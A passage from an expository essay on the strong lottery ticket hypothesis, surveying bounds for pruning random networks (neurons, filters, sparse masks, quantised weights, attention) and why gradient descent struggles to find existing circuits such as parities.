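The comparison with weight deletion is complicated by a difference in the output neuron. In the logarithmic construction, the output neuron applies ReLU to its weighted sum, which produces the target's bend. The starting network of Ferré and colleagues has no final ReLU. Without one, weight deletion would also need at least on the order of 1/ε neurons for this target. Deleting one of a neuron's two weights on a path moves its bend to t = 0 or removes it, but never moves it to t = −1, so some random neuron would already have to bend near −1. Even with a final ReLU, neuron deletion would probably remain much weaker, because the stray bends would stay wherever the target's output is positive, but the theorems don't cover that case.

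The requirement that some neuron bend where the target does gives a second theorem, for output weights drawn from a bell curve. For any target neuron of the same length, the hidden layer needs at least about √d log(d)/ε neurons, because on each of d − 1 paths at least one neuron has to bend very close to the target's bend. The proof doesn't use the output weights, so the bound also applies to weighted sums whose coefficients we choose freely. The commenter's linear combinations therefore can't reproduce a single new neuron to within ε on every input unless the number of random neurons grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. This standard is stricter than the one for a detector that only has to be right about most photographs.

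Ferré and colleagues conjecture that neuron deletion actually needs a width exponential in the number of inputs, and that in this respect no strategy does better than the trivial one of keeping the single neuron that happens to point in the right direction.

### Deleting whole filters

Engineers would prefer to delete whole neurons because that leaves a smaller, dense network, which ordinary hardware runs faster. Deleting scattered weights leaves irregular gaps whose positions the computer has to track. Without much loss of accuracy, engineers can usually remove about 70% of a trained network's weights by deleting whole neurons, compared with 95% by deleting individual weights.

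*Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale, 2023) proves a more favourable result for convolutional networks. In these networks, the counterpart of a neuron is a filter, a block of weights that the network slides across the image to produce one output channel. As in the 2020 theorems, the random network has twice as many layers as the target, with an extra layer of random filters before each layer that imitates the target.

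A block mask first deletes connections so that each extra filter is connected to only one input channel, in a regular pattern that is the same for every target. The rest of the mask removes whole filters, and which ones it removes depends on the target.

Removing a filter also removes all the weights that lead out of it, so the same subset of filters has to produce every weight in the target's layer that depends on a given input channel. This is a subset sum problem with lists of numbers in place of single numbers. If the target layer has 64 filters of size 3 × 3, each list has 576 entries, and one subset must bring all 576 sums close to their targets. Applying Lueker's theorem directly would require exponentially many filters. The entries of each list are also not independent, because they share the random incoming weight as a factor, so Da Cunha and colleagues had to prove a new version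 of the theorem that allows for this dependence.

For a target layer whose filters have d positions and c output channels, the number of random filters per input channel must be about

d⁵c⁵ log²(dc·c′l/ε)

where c′ is the number of input channels and l the number of layers. This is polynomial in the size of the layer but only polylogarithmic in 1/ε. It does not contradict the result of Ferré and colleagues. The block mask has already deleted most of each filter's incoming weights, so the extra filters respond to one channel at a time and can only bend at zero. What makes neuron deletion so weak is that every neuron arrives with all its connections, and a fixed, regular pattern of deletions is enough to avoid that.

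The bound still requires far too many filters for practical use. For 3 × 3 filters with 64 channels in and out, ten layers and ε = 0.01, it gives about 2 × 10^16 filters per input channel, leaving out its constant. The paper's conference version gave about 2 × 10^21 for the same layer. Da Cunha and colleagues conjecture that the number of random lists actually needed grows almost linearly with their length, which would reduce the requirement much further.

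### The tangent space

Wentworth proposed to replace subnetworks with something else that is present at initialisation. Write the network's output as f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ the list of all its weights, and let θ₀ be their random starting values. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the output is approximately

f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀)

The last factor is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the output changes with that weight. Each slope depends on the input, so it is a function of x. The tangent space is the set of all functions we can make by adding combinations of these slopes to the initial network. On this account, the lottery tickets are the functions in the tangent space, and training picks one that fits the data.

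The slope for a weight on the output neuron is the output of the hidden neuron it comes from. The tangent space therefore includes every weighted sum of the outputs of the neurons in the last hidden layer, which is what the commenter had asked for. It also has an ingredient for every weight in the earlier layers, so a network with a billion weights has a billion ingredients in total.

The commenter argued that if training stays within the tangent space, gradient descent can succeed only when a suitable combination of ingredients already exists. Since gradient descent does train networks to recognise dogs, the commenter concluded that random networks must contain dog detectors after all. A reply in the thread accepted something close to this but broadened the meaning of "detector" from a neuron to include a parameter whose slope, as a function of the photograph, is high for dogs. The combination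 may also draw on parameters from the whole network, not just one layer. As with a mask, the information that picks out dogs is in the choice of Δθ, which comes from the training data.

Wentworth based his proposal on research showing that the weights of very wide networks change little during training, so the linear approximation stays accurate. Fitting the data then amounts to solving a system of linear equations, one for each training example. Another commenter objected that the initial gradient would mostly serve whatever is common in the data. With 100 copies of one example and one of another, the gradient would favour fitting the first 100 times as strongly. Wentworth answered that many gradient steps can solve a system of linear equations even though a single step does not. The gradient's direction changes as the network fits the common examples, even though the slopes that make up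 the tangent space stay the same.

In experiments, the exact solution to the linear problem in the limit of infinite width generally performs somewhat worse than the real networks. Wentworth acknowledged that most of these tests used fairly easy problems, on which other methods already worked well.

He also acknowledged a more serious weakness, that the account can't explain how networks learn new features. In the tangent space, every neuron keeps responding to the same inputs as it did at the start. For example, let f(x) = uσ(wx) be a network with a single hidden neuron, with u = 0.5 and w = 2. For positive x, the slope with respect to u is 2x and the slope with respect to w is 0.5x. For negative x, both slopes are zero, so no combination of them makes the network respond to a negative input. Actual training could do this by moving w from 2 to −2, which would make the neuron respond to negative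 inputs instead of positive ones.

Malach and colleagues note that researchers had found this kind of analysis to have much the same limits as random features, including that it can't efficiently approximate a single ReLU neuron. If trained networks detect dogs using neurons that have come to respond to ears and fur, the tangent space at initialisation leaves out the part of training that produced those neurons.

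## 2022 to 2026: sharper counts for sparse masks, limited precision and attention

During the dispute over intact networks and whole neurons, other researchers refined the logarithmic bound for deleting individual weights. The two kinds of proof from 2020 had left a trade-off between the size of the starting network and the number of weights kept. Malach and colleagues keep only four weights for each target weight, but they start from an immense network. Pensia and colleagues start from a network of modest size but keep about ten weights for each target weight.

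### Keeping exactly k of n numbers

In *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Emanuele Natale and colleagues work out the cases in between. They require the subset to contain exactly k of the n random numbers, so the number of available subsets is the binomial coefficient C(n, k) instead of 2^n. A set of 40 numbers has about 138 billion subsets of size 20, but only 91,390 of size 4.

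A sum of k uniform numbers between −1 and 1 has variance k/3, so for a target near zero the earlier estimate becomes

expected hits ≈ C(n, k) × 2ε / √(2πk/3)

With n = 40 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 430 million expected hits for subsets of 20 and about 600 for subsets of 4, so four numbers are plenty at that accuracy. At ε = 0.000001, subsets of 20 still give about 43,000 expected hits, but subsets of 4 give only 0.06, so using subsets of 4 would require a larger pool.

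The theorem says how much larger. It uses the fact that C(n, k) is roughly 2 to the power n·h(k/n), where

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

is the binary entropy. It equals 1 when q is a half, 0.47 when q is a tenth and 0.08 when q is a hundredth. For k up to n/2, the theorem states that if

n ≥ log₂(k/ε) / h(k/n)

then any one target between −√k and √k has at least a fixed chance of lying within ε of a sum of exactly k numbers. This chance doesn't shrink as ε gets smaller. The table shows what the condition requires for ε = 0.000001.

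| Numbers kept (k) | Random numbers required (n) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 368,000 | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 1,042 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 161 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 43 | 12% |
| 12 | 24 | 50% |

Most of the reduction in pool size comes from the first few numbers kept. Keeping two instead of one makes the pool about 350 times smaller, because the number of pairs grows with the square of n. Keeping 12 instead of 5 only shrinks the pool from 43 to 24, and it more than doubles the number of surviving weights. Picking out one of the available subsets takes about 20 bits in every row, so a sparser mask does not give a shorter description of the target.

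The proof has to rule out that the hits come in clumps, with many in some draws of the random numbers and none in most. If Y is the number of subsets that hit the target, then

P(Y > 0) ≥ (E[Y])² / E[Y²]

and clumping makes the right-hand side small. Suppose one randomly chosen subset hits. Natale and colleagues show that a second random subset is then at most a constant factor more likely to hit than it was before. If the two subsets are identical, the second certainly hits, but the condition on n makes this coincidence rare enough. If they share most of their members, the second is more likely to hit than usual, but such large overlaps are also rare. In all other cases the second subset has enough new numbers that the success of the first makes little difference.

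A network needs more than a fixed chance for one target. To reach every target with probability at least 1 − ε, the proof divides a larger pool into separate groups, each with its own chance of success. The number of groups grows with log(k/ε), which adds a second logarithmic factor. For a target with l layers of width d, a random network of doubled depth then needs on the order of

d² log²(d²l/ε) / h(γ)

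weights per target layer, where γ is the share of weights that the mask keeps. When γ is constant, this is worse by a logarithmic factor than the bound of Pensia and colleagues. Natale and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove that factor.

The division by h(γ) is unavoidable because, when γ ≤ 1/2, a network with m weights has at most 2^(m·h(γ)) masks that keep a fraction γ or less of them. For linear maps of width 500 and ε = 0.01, the minimum number of random weights is 1.41 million with no limit on the mask's density. It rises to 3.0 million if the mask may keep only 10% of the weights, and to 17.5 million if it may keep only 1%. The same count explains why the subnetworks of Pensia and colleagues are so dense. A starting network with only twice the minimum for unrestricted masks must keep at least 11% of its weights for some targets.

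### Letting the weights move a little

All the theorems so far hold the random weights exactly at their initial values. Xiong, Liao and Kyrillidis (2022), in *Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with ε-perturbation*, allow each weight to move slightly as well. This brings the theory closer to the procedure of Frankle and Carbin, in which training changes the weights before pruning. Let r be the largest permitted movement (the ε of the title) and let ε remain the error of the approximation. The number of random weights that they require for each target weight is then of the order

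log(1/ε) / log(5/4 + r/2) + log(1/ε) / (1 + r)

Both terms shrink as r grows, but only by a constant factor. At r = 0.1, the first term is 15% smaller than at r = 0 and the second is 9% smaller. For convenience, the proof also sets the first table of random weights in each pair to 1 and −1, lets only the second table vary, and assumes that no target weight exceeds 1/2 in absolute value.

Movement should save much more than this. If each of a subset's k members can move by up to r, their sum can move by up to kr, so the subset succeeds whenever its original sum is within ε + kr of the target. With ε = 0.0001, r = 0.001 and five members, the tolerance grows 51-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0051. Since one more random number roughly halves the achievable error, this saves about six numbers. If r stays fixed while ε shrinks, the tolerance never falls below kr, so the required number eventually stops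 growing. The formula instead keeps growing with log(1/ε), even at r = 1.5, where a single weight can move to any target between −1/2 and 1/2.

Xiong and colleagues tested the subset sums on a trained digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons. They looked for the smallest number of candidates that worked in at least eight of ten random draws. This number fell as they raised the permitted movement from zero to ten times the error, but each increase reduced it by less. One would expect this pattern if the number depends on the logarithm of the tolerance.

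In these calculations, the movements are chosen using the target's weights. Xiong and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent finds useful movements without using those weights. They took a network with 500 neurons in each hidden layer and initial weights between −1/2 and 1/2, and trained it on MNIST for 100 passes over the data, keeping every weight within r of its starting value. They then froze the weights and ran edge-popup for 50 passes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

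| Permitted movement (r) | Nothing deleted | 50% deleted | 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 85 | 73 |
| 0.02 | 68 | 87 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 90 | 77 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 76 | 17 |

Even tiny movements can encode a lot of information about the task when every weight can move. With r = 0.02, less than a tenth of the average size of an initial weight, accuracy without any deletion rose from about chance to 68%. Once r reached 0.04, no mask did better than keeping every weight. At r = 0.4, deleting 80% of the weights ruined the network, presumably because training had made the weights depend on one another.

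Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds movements that make pruning easier, but their evidence is weak. With half the weights deleted, accuracy rises by only five points between r = 0 and r = 0.1, and neighbouring settings differ by up to three points in either direction. The larger gains occur when few or no weights are deleted, where ordinary training would help anyway. The mask search also started from an accuracy well below what Zhou and colleagues had reached on MNIST without moving any weights.

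### Weights stored in a few bits

Computers store each weight in a limited number of bits, so in practice random weights come from a finite set of values. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) adapts the subset sum argument to this case. (Aakash Kumar is not the Kumar of *No Free Prune*.) The weights are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and multiplying them by a constant turns them into the whole numbers from −M to M, where M is about 128 for eight-bit weights.

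Suppose each subset sum may miss its target by up to Δ steps. According to their theorem, n random whole numbers are very likely to reach every target from −M to M once n is comfortably above

C log((M + 1) / (Δ + 1))

The fraction is roughly the number of targets that can still be told apart at this tolerance. The bound on the chance of failure falls exponentially as n increases further. On a very fine grid, an error of ε corresponds to Δ = εM, and the expression becomes C log(1/ε), the bound for continuous weights. When Δ = 0, the expression becomes C log(M + 1), the number required to match every target exactly.

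Exact matches matter because errors add up over the whole network. If each weight can be off by one grid step, the theorem for networks requires a grid spacing of 10^−8, or about 27 bits per weight, for a target with 500,000 weights and ε = 0.01. If every subset sum is exact, the weights have no rounding errors to add up, so the grid can be much coarser.

The proof doesn't fully cover exact matches, because the theorem for networks assumes that Δ is at least 1 and one step of the subset sum proof divides by Δ. The gap looks repairable. The number of targets still out of reach is a whole number, so once its expected value is far below one, it is probably zero. Kumar and Natale had also proved a result for exact matches in 2025, using the problem of splitting numbers into two equal groups, but with a much weaker limit on the chance of failure.

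In an extreme case of limited precision, the starting network's weights are only 1 and −1. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Kartik Sreenivasan and colleagues, who prune such a network to approximate targets with continuous weights. The starting network's width grows with d log²(dl/ε), and its depth grows with l log(dl/ε) instead of being just double the target's.

The constant in the new proof is much larger than simulations suggest is necessary. The proof uses C = 60/log(17/16), or about 990 with natural logarithms, so for M = 128 the guarantee requires at least about 4,800 random numbers per weight. In the simulations, Kumar and colleagues drew 20,000 random sets for each setting and recorded how large the sets had to be for more than 99% of them to hit the target 42 exactly. The required size grew in line with C log M, with C about 1.5.

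The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, 1.5 means that about one more number is needed each time M doubles, which agrees with counting subsets. The figure must then be the slope of a line that also has a constant term, because without that term the formula would give seven numbers for M = 128, and their 128 subsets would miss the target more often than not. The simulations also tested a single target, whereas the theorem covers all targets at once.

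As a practical test, they took the roughly 25 million trained weights of ResNet-50 in an eight-bit format and solved a subset sum problem for each. This took about 33 minutes on a CPU without parallel computation, or about 80 microseconds per weight. The 2020 test with handwritten digits took about seven seconds of one core's time per weight, but it solved a different kind of problem. It searched for the best subset of 21 real numbers, whereas with small whole numbers any exact match will do, and a computer can keep a short list of every reachable sum.

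As in the 2020 test, the trained weights were the input, so the 33 minutes were spent copying a known network, not finding one. The test also measured only running time, not the accuracy of a pruned random network. The eight-bit format was floating-point, so its values were unevenly spaced, unlike those in the theorem's grid.

### Networks with built-in symmetries

If a mask deleted one of a convolution's connections at one position in an image but kept it at another, the result would no longer be a convolution. Ferbach and colleagues avoid this by writing every layer as a sum of fixed building blocks that respect the symmetry, each with its own random coefficient, and letting the mask delete only coefficients. A 3 × 3 convolution from one channel to another has nine coefficients, one for each position in the grid. Other sets of blocks handle rotations of an image or reorderings of the nodes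 in a graph.

As in the earlier constructions, two random layers imitate one target layer. In the first layer, the mask keeps only coefficients that copy and scale a channel. ReLU then acts on scaled copies of the input, so choosing which coefficients to keep in the second layer becomes a set of separate subset sum problems. This removes the need to assume that all inputs are positive, as an earlier proof for convolutional networks did.

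The random network must again be twice as deep as the target and wider by a logarithmic factor, but this factor applies to far fewer parameters. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 channels in and out has 36,864 coefficients. If the images are 32 pixels wide and high, a fully connected layer between the same channels would have 4.3 billion weights.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent a text as a sequence of items, each a list of d numbers. An attention head multiplies every item by three tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares each item's query with the other items' keys to get a score for each pair. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head then averages the values according to these shares and multiplies the result by a fourth table. Multi-head attention runs several heads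 side by side and adds their outputs.

The earlier proofs use two random tables to imitate one target table, so they seem to require extra layers. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Hikari Otsuka and colleagues avoid these by using pairs of tables that attention already has. If W_Q and W_K are the tables for queries and keys, each of which is d_K numbers long, the score for items x_i and x_j is

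x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j / √d_K

There is no ReLU between the two tables, so the score depends only on their product. The target's two tables therefore merge into a single d × d table, and the starting network has two random tables to imitate it with. Each entry of the merged table becomes a subset sum of products of random weights. The value and output tables form a second pair and work the same way.

So only the queries, keys and values have to become longer. For a target with H heads whose tables have spectral norm at most 1, the theorem requires their lengths to be at least

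n_K = C d log(8Hα³d^(3/2) / ε) for queries and keys

n_V = C d log(2Hαd^(3/2) / ε) for values

where α limits the size of the inputs. A suitable mask then exists with probability at least 1 − ε.

Despite the logarithm, the required lengths are large for real transformers, because they scale with d, while an actual head usually has much shorter queries and keys. The smallest standard version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has d = 768 and 12 heads, with queries and keys of length 64. For ε = 0.01 and the smallest α that the theorem allows, about 28, the required length is about 22,000 before multiplying by C, roughly 350 times the original. The theorem guarantees an imitation of any merged 768 × 768 table and does not use the fact that a product of two tables with inner length 64 is much more restricted.

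Otsuka and colleagues prove that small errors in thousands of scores don't add up over a long text when softmax turns the scores into shares. If every score is off by at most 0.01, each share changes by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 2%, whether the text has ten items or ten thousand. The limit on the error in the weighted average therefore doesn't depend on the text's length.

The proof also requires unusually large random weights for queries and keys, drawn uniformly between −n_K^(1/4) and n_K^(1/4). Multiplying a query by a key then gives an extra factor of √n_K, which cancels the division by √n_K in the attention score.

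A further theorem covers whole transformers without normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between the other parts. Most real transformers use these layers. Errors pass from block to block, so the expressions inside the logarithms have exponents that grow with the square of the number of blocks. The required lengths can therefore grow quadratically with depth.

Otsuka and colleagues tested the construction on small models with one attention head, using the task of estimating the speed of points moving around a circle. They used subset sums to find the masks and averaged the error over 100 random starting networks. The error followed 0.8·e^(−0.06n), where n is the dimension of the queries and keys, so it halved each time n grew by about 12. It stayed bounded as the sequences grew longer. Stacking more blocks made the error larger, but it still fell at about the same rate as n increased.

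In a more realistic test, they ran edge-popup on three sizes of GPT-2 using Wikipedia articles. Multiplying the random query and key weights by 64^(1/4), about 2.8, lowered the subnetworks' loss and brought it closer to that of trained models. Smaller and larger factors did worse. The finding is useful for anyone searching for masks, but it is weak evidence for the theorem because the queries and keys kept their ordinary length, GPT-2 has normalisation layers, and the experiment cannot show whether the scaling produced better subnetworks or made good ones easier to find. The factor makes the initial attention scores eight times as large, which could help the search by making the attention less uniform.

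The table compares the size requirements, leaving out constant factors. In the row for symmetric networks, c is the number of channels and s measures the set of building blocks.

| Result | What the mask deletes | Required width or length | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logarithmic bound (2020) | Individual weights | d log(d²l/ε) | Doubled depth, limited target weights |
| Fixed share γ kept | All but a share γ of the weights | d log²(d²l/ε) / h(γ) | As above, layers of equal width |
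| Weights may move by r | Individual weights | d log(d²l/ε) × [1/log(5/4 + r/2) + 1/(1 + r)] | As above, first table of each pair set to ±1 |
| Limited precision | Individual weights | d log((M + 1)/(Δ + 1)) | Doubled depth, target and random weights on the same grid |
| Symmetric networks | Coefficients of building blocks | c log(c²sl/ε) | Doubled depth, target and starting network share the symmetry |
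| Multi-head attention | Individual weights in all four tables | d log(Hα³d^(3/2)/ε) | No added layers, enlarged query and key weights |

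## Why a circuit can be present and still be out of gradient descent's reach

The counting arguments show that a suitable mask exists. Someone who already has the target's weights can also compute one, because the construction splits into many small, independent problems. Each target weight has a pool of about C log₂(1/ε) random numbers. A pool of that size has (1/ε)^C subsets, so even trying all of them takes time polynomial in 1/ε. Subset sum problems are hard in general, but small ones are quick to solve, as the ResNet-50 test showed.

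Labelled photographs provide far less information for finding the mask. They show only whether the network's final output is right, and that output depends on the whole mask. Whether keeping one weight helps depends on which other weights the mask keeps, so the search no longer splits into small problems that can be solved separately.

### Finding the best mask from data

Malach and colleagues argue that no efficient method can always find the best mask from data. If one existed, we could use it to learn an unknown two-layer network from examples by running it on a random three-layer network of polynomial width. Their existence theorem implies that the random network very probably contains a close copy of the best two-layer network, so the best mask must do about as well. The method would therefore learn two-layer ReLU networks efficiently for any distribution of inputs, which earlier work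 had shown to be impossible "under certain hardness assumptions".

Malach and colleagues do not name these assumptions. Results of this kind assume that some other problem has no fast algorithm, which nobody has proved. One such problem is learning parities, where the learner must find which inputs determine whether a count is even or odd. Barak, Edelman and colleagues note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that Surbhi Goel and others used its presumed hardness in 2019 to derive hardness results for neural networks.

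The argument rules out only a method that works for every distribution of inputs and always returns the best mask. Edge-popup can still find good masks for photographs. The same reasoning applies to ordinary training, because a method that always found the best weights would learn two-layer networks too. Parity is the most studied example of how a particular circuit can be present and still hard to find.

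### Five switches out of fifty

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, use a light bulb to describe the problem. Suppose only five of fifty switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of those five always changes whether it is lit. The learner sees random settings of all fifty switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which of the 2,118,760 possible sets of five is the right one.

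A small ReLU network can compute the answer once we know the set. Let s be the number of relevant switches that are on, and let the label y be 1 if s is even and −1 if it is odd. Then

y = 1 − 2σ(s) + 4σ(s−1) − 4σ(s−2) + 4σ(s−3) − 4σ(s−4)

For s = 3, this gives 1 − 6 + 8 − 4 = −1. The circuit needs only five hidden neurons. Each adds up the five relevant switches with weight 1 and has its own bias.

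The logarithmic theorem of 2020 applies to this circuit if we treat the biases as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. We also have to shrink the inputs and weights to meet the theorem's size conditions, so the copy must be accurate to about 0.001 for its output to have the right sign. If we ignore the constant in the theorem's width bound, the random network needs four layers of weights and intermediate layers about 800 neurons wide.

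The theorem covers all targets of this size at once, so the same random network very probably contains a circuit for each of the 2,118,760 sets, and only the examples can determine which circuit is the right one.

In principle, very few examples are enough to identify the right set of switches. A wrong set fits any one example with probability 1/2, so with two million possible sets, we expect only about 0.002 wrong ones to fit all of 30 examples. A computer can check that many sets almost instantly, but if ten switches out of 1,000 matter, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets, which is too many to check this way.

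When every label is correct, each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations, finds the relevant switches quickly. This method fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. In 2003, Michael Alekhnovich first explicitly stated the conjecture that every method then needs a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k, where n is the total number of switches and k is the number of relevant ones. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this conjecture.

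### Why the gradient hardly depends on the answer

Gradient descent relies on small changes that each reduce the loss, but a partly correct set of switches predicts parity no better than chance. Suppose a candidate set has four switches right and one wrong. Its prediction is correct exactly when the wrong switch and the missing one are in the same position, which happens half the time. A candidate with no correct switches does just as well. More generally, if we write the labels as 1 and −1, the product of any two different parities averages exactly zero over all inputs, so the parities are called orthogonal.

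Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turn this into a limit on the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label and g_j(x) the slope of the output with respect to weight j. For a squared-error loss, the exact gradient is an average over all possible inputs, and its entry for weight j is

E[p(x)g_j(x)] − E[h(x)g_j(x)]

The first term is the same whichever switches matter. All the information about the target is in the second term, the correlation between the target and the function g_j. Because the possible targets are orthogonal, the squares of their correlations with g_j cannot add up to more than E[g_j²], much as the squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length. With N possible targets, the average squared correlation is therefore at most E[g_j²]/N. Adding this up over all the weights gives

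variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/N

where G² is the sum of E[g_j²] over all weights.

For five switches out of fifty, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/1,456 in size. If any subset of the fifty switches might be the relevant one, N is 2^50 and the bound falls to about G/34,000,000, a fraction of G comparable to the relative rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for every network design and at any fixed setting of the weights, including a random network that contains the right circuit.

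Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this by training a network to compute the parity of a random subset of its d inputs. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, which is wide enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At around 30 inputs, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

### Exact, noisy and sampled gradients

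How much this small signal limits gradient descent depends on how precisely the learner can measure the gradient. With an exact gradient, a single step can be enough, as Barak and colleagues show for one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 and whose inputs are 1 or −1. Their calculation requires an even number of relevant inputs and an odd total. With four relevant inputs out of 51, the four relevant slopes have a size of about 0.00115, compared with 0.00007 for the other 47, so a learner could pick out the four largest.

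A learner who estimates these slopes from m examples makes an error of about 0.7/√m in each. The learner needs about 380,000 examples just to reduce the error to the size of the relevant slopes, although 30 examples are enough to determine the answer. In general, the number of examples this method needs grows like n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors.

The main tool for analysing noisy gradients is Michael Kearns's statistical query model. In this model, the learner can't look at individual examples. It can only query the average of some quantity over all inputs, and the answer may be slightly wrong. Gradient descent with noisy gradients fits this description. With a constant amount of noise, learning a parity of k out of n inputs takes on the order of n^k queries.

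Edelman and colleagues restate this limit in terms of training. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps and τ the size of the errors in the gradient, when the slopes of the network's output are at most 1. If

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ C(n, k)

then for some set of k inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first T steps do not depend on the target at all. Take a network with a million weights, errors of 0.001 and δ = 0.01. For ten relevant inputs out of 1,000, the formula allows the first 1.3 billion steps to carry no information about the answer. For five out of fifty, the same settings don't rule out success even in the first step.

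The errors in this proof are adversarial, taking whatever values best hide the target. Errors from rounding and random sampling are not adversarial, so the theorem does not show that ordinary SGD must fail.

Small batches leave even more room for gradient descent to succeed. The gradient for one example is (p(x) − y) times the slopes, so it depends directly on that example's label instead of on an average over all inputs. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs, so the 2017 bound doesn't prove that SGD fails. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had already expressed the belief that gradient descent could learn random parities in polynomial time from a starting network that, unlike an ordinary random one, was carefully designed for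 the task, even without knowledge of the target.

Barak and colleagues used ordinary SGD to train 15 network configurations on 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which two, three or four were relevant, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. With n inputs, of which k were relevant, the number of steps grew like n raised to a power proportional to k. Four relevant inputs can be chosen from 30 in 27,405 ways, so the limit of 100,000 steps is less than four times the number of possible sets.

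The 2017 experiment's failure at 30 inputs is consistent with these successes, because its target could depend on any subset of the inputs. There are about a billion such subsets, and a typical one contains about 15 inputs.

In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none of the almost immediate successes that random guessing would sometimes produce, so SGD was not simply guessing sets at random. The loss stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly, while measurements of the weights showed steady progress throughout. Barak and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network whose width depends on k but not on n can learn the parity, provided each batch has on the order of n^k log n examples and the initial weights follow a special scheme.

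In some of the successful runs, the network had only one neuron, with a sine wave as its activation function. The existence theorems apply only when the starting network is larger than the target, so they don't guarantee a parity circuit in this one. Gradient descent can therefore learn a parity without the extra weights that guarantee a ready-made circuit. Even with those extra weights, the gradient signal is still weak.

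### Width as a parallel search

A large network can still make this problem easier. Edelman and colleagues start each hidden neuron with weight 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and weight 0 on the rest. A neuron has a chance of about (s/n)^k of including all k relevant inputs. If it does, training only has to separate them from the other inputs in that group, which takes fewer examples. A smaller s makes such neurons rarer but reduces the data they need.

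The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on a fixed set of examples. All weights can change during training, including those that started at zero. The next table shows the formulas' values for four relevant inputs out of 100, leaving out constants and a factor logarithmic in the number of examples.

| Inputs per neuron at the start (s) | Hidden neurons, (n/s)^k | Training examples, n²(s/k)^(k−1) |
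|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 20 million |
| 20 | 625 | 1.25 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 156,000 |

The number of training steps in the theorem depends on k and the permitted error, but not on n. Across the table, making the groups smaller cuts the data needed by a factor of more than 100 but increases the width 625-fold. The right inputs must still be found, but the extra width lets many neurons search for them in parallel.

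Edelman and colleagues call the lucky neurons lottery tickets. Like Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets, these neurons have initial weights that make them easier to train. They do not compute the parity before training, and no single ReLU neuron could.

A neuron can also start with only s inputs, fewer than the k that the parity depends on. If all s are relevant, training only has to find the other k − s. The required width is then about (n/k)^s, and the required number of examples is about (n/k)^(k−s−1). Edelman and colleagues prove that a single gradient step then produces a subnetwork that approximately computes the parity, but they don't prove that further training makes the whole network compute it.

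The remaining case, s = k, is closest to the popular idea that training merely selects an existing circuit. With about n^k neurons, some will start with exactly the right inputs. For five switches out of fifty, we expect one such neuron in every 2.1 million. Edelman and colleagues believe that gradient descent could learn to select the subnetwork of these neurons from few examples, but they leave the proof to future work.

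They also ran about 200,000 training experiments, with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, and with fewer examples and steps. When k of the n inputs were relevant, wide networks could learn from far fewer than n^k examples, which is a million for three relevant inputs out of 100. Sparse starting weights helped further, and in smaller tests, connecting each neuron to two inputs worked best. Wide networks with ordinary dense starting weights showed similar benefits, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

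Barak and colleagues found that extra width stopped speeding up training beyond a certain point. However, they trained the network on new examples at every step rather than on a small dataset, and width seems to matter most when data are scarce. Edelman and colleagues found some support for this on 16 standard tasks with tables of real data, where wide networks usually did better on small samples, but they describe these tests as preliminary.

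### Smooth functions and good networks near the start

For smooth functions, statisticians have proved that gradient descent can make use of subnetworks present at initialisation. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, study regression, the problem of estimating a function of d inputs from n noisy observations. Their networks use the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) instead of ReLU. The method has three steps:

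1. Draw a very wide network with random weights, but set all the output weights to zero.
2. In every hidden layer after the first, let each neuron keep r randomly chosen incoming connections and delete the others. This choice ignores the data.
3. Train the remaining weights by gradient descent, with step sizes that add up to about 1.

The proof begins with the fact that a weighted sum of small networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth function. A wide enough random network very probably contains near copies of all these small networks, with every weight within 1/n³ of its intended value. Changing only the output weights is then enough to approximate the function well.

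The extra width also brings this good network close to the starting point. When there are many copies of each small network, they can share the output weight that one copy would otherwise need, so each output weight only has to move slightly away from zero. Near the starting point, gradient descent behaves almost as it would on a linear model, where every downhill path leads towards the best fit. The theorem bounds the expected squared error by

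c (log n)^(4dL+3) × n^(−2p/(2p+d))

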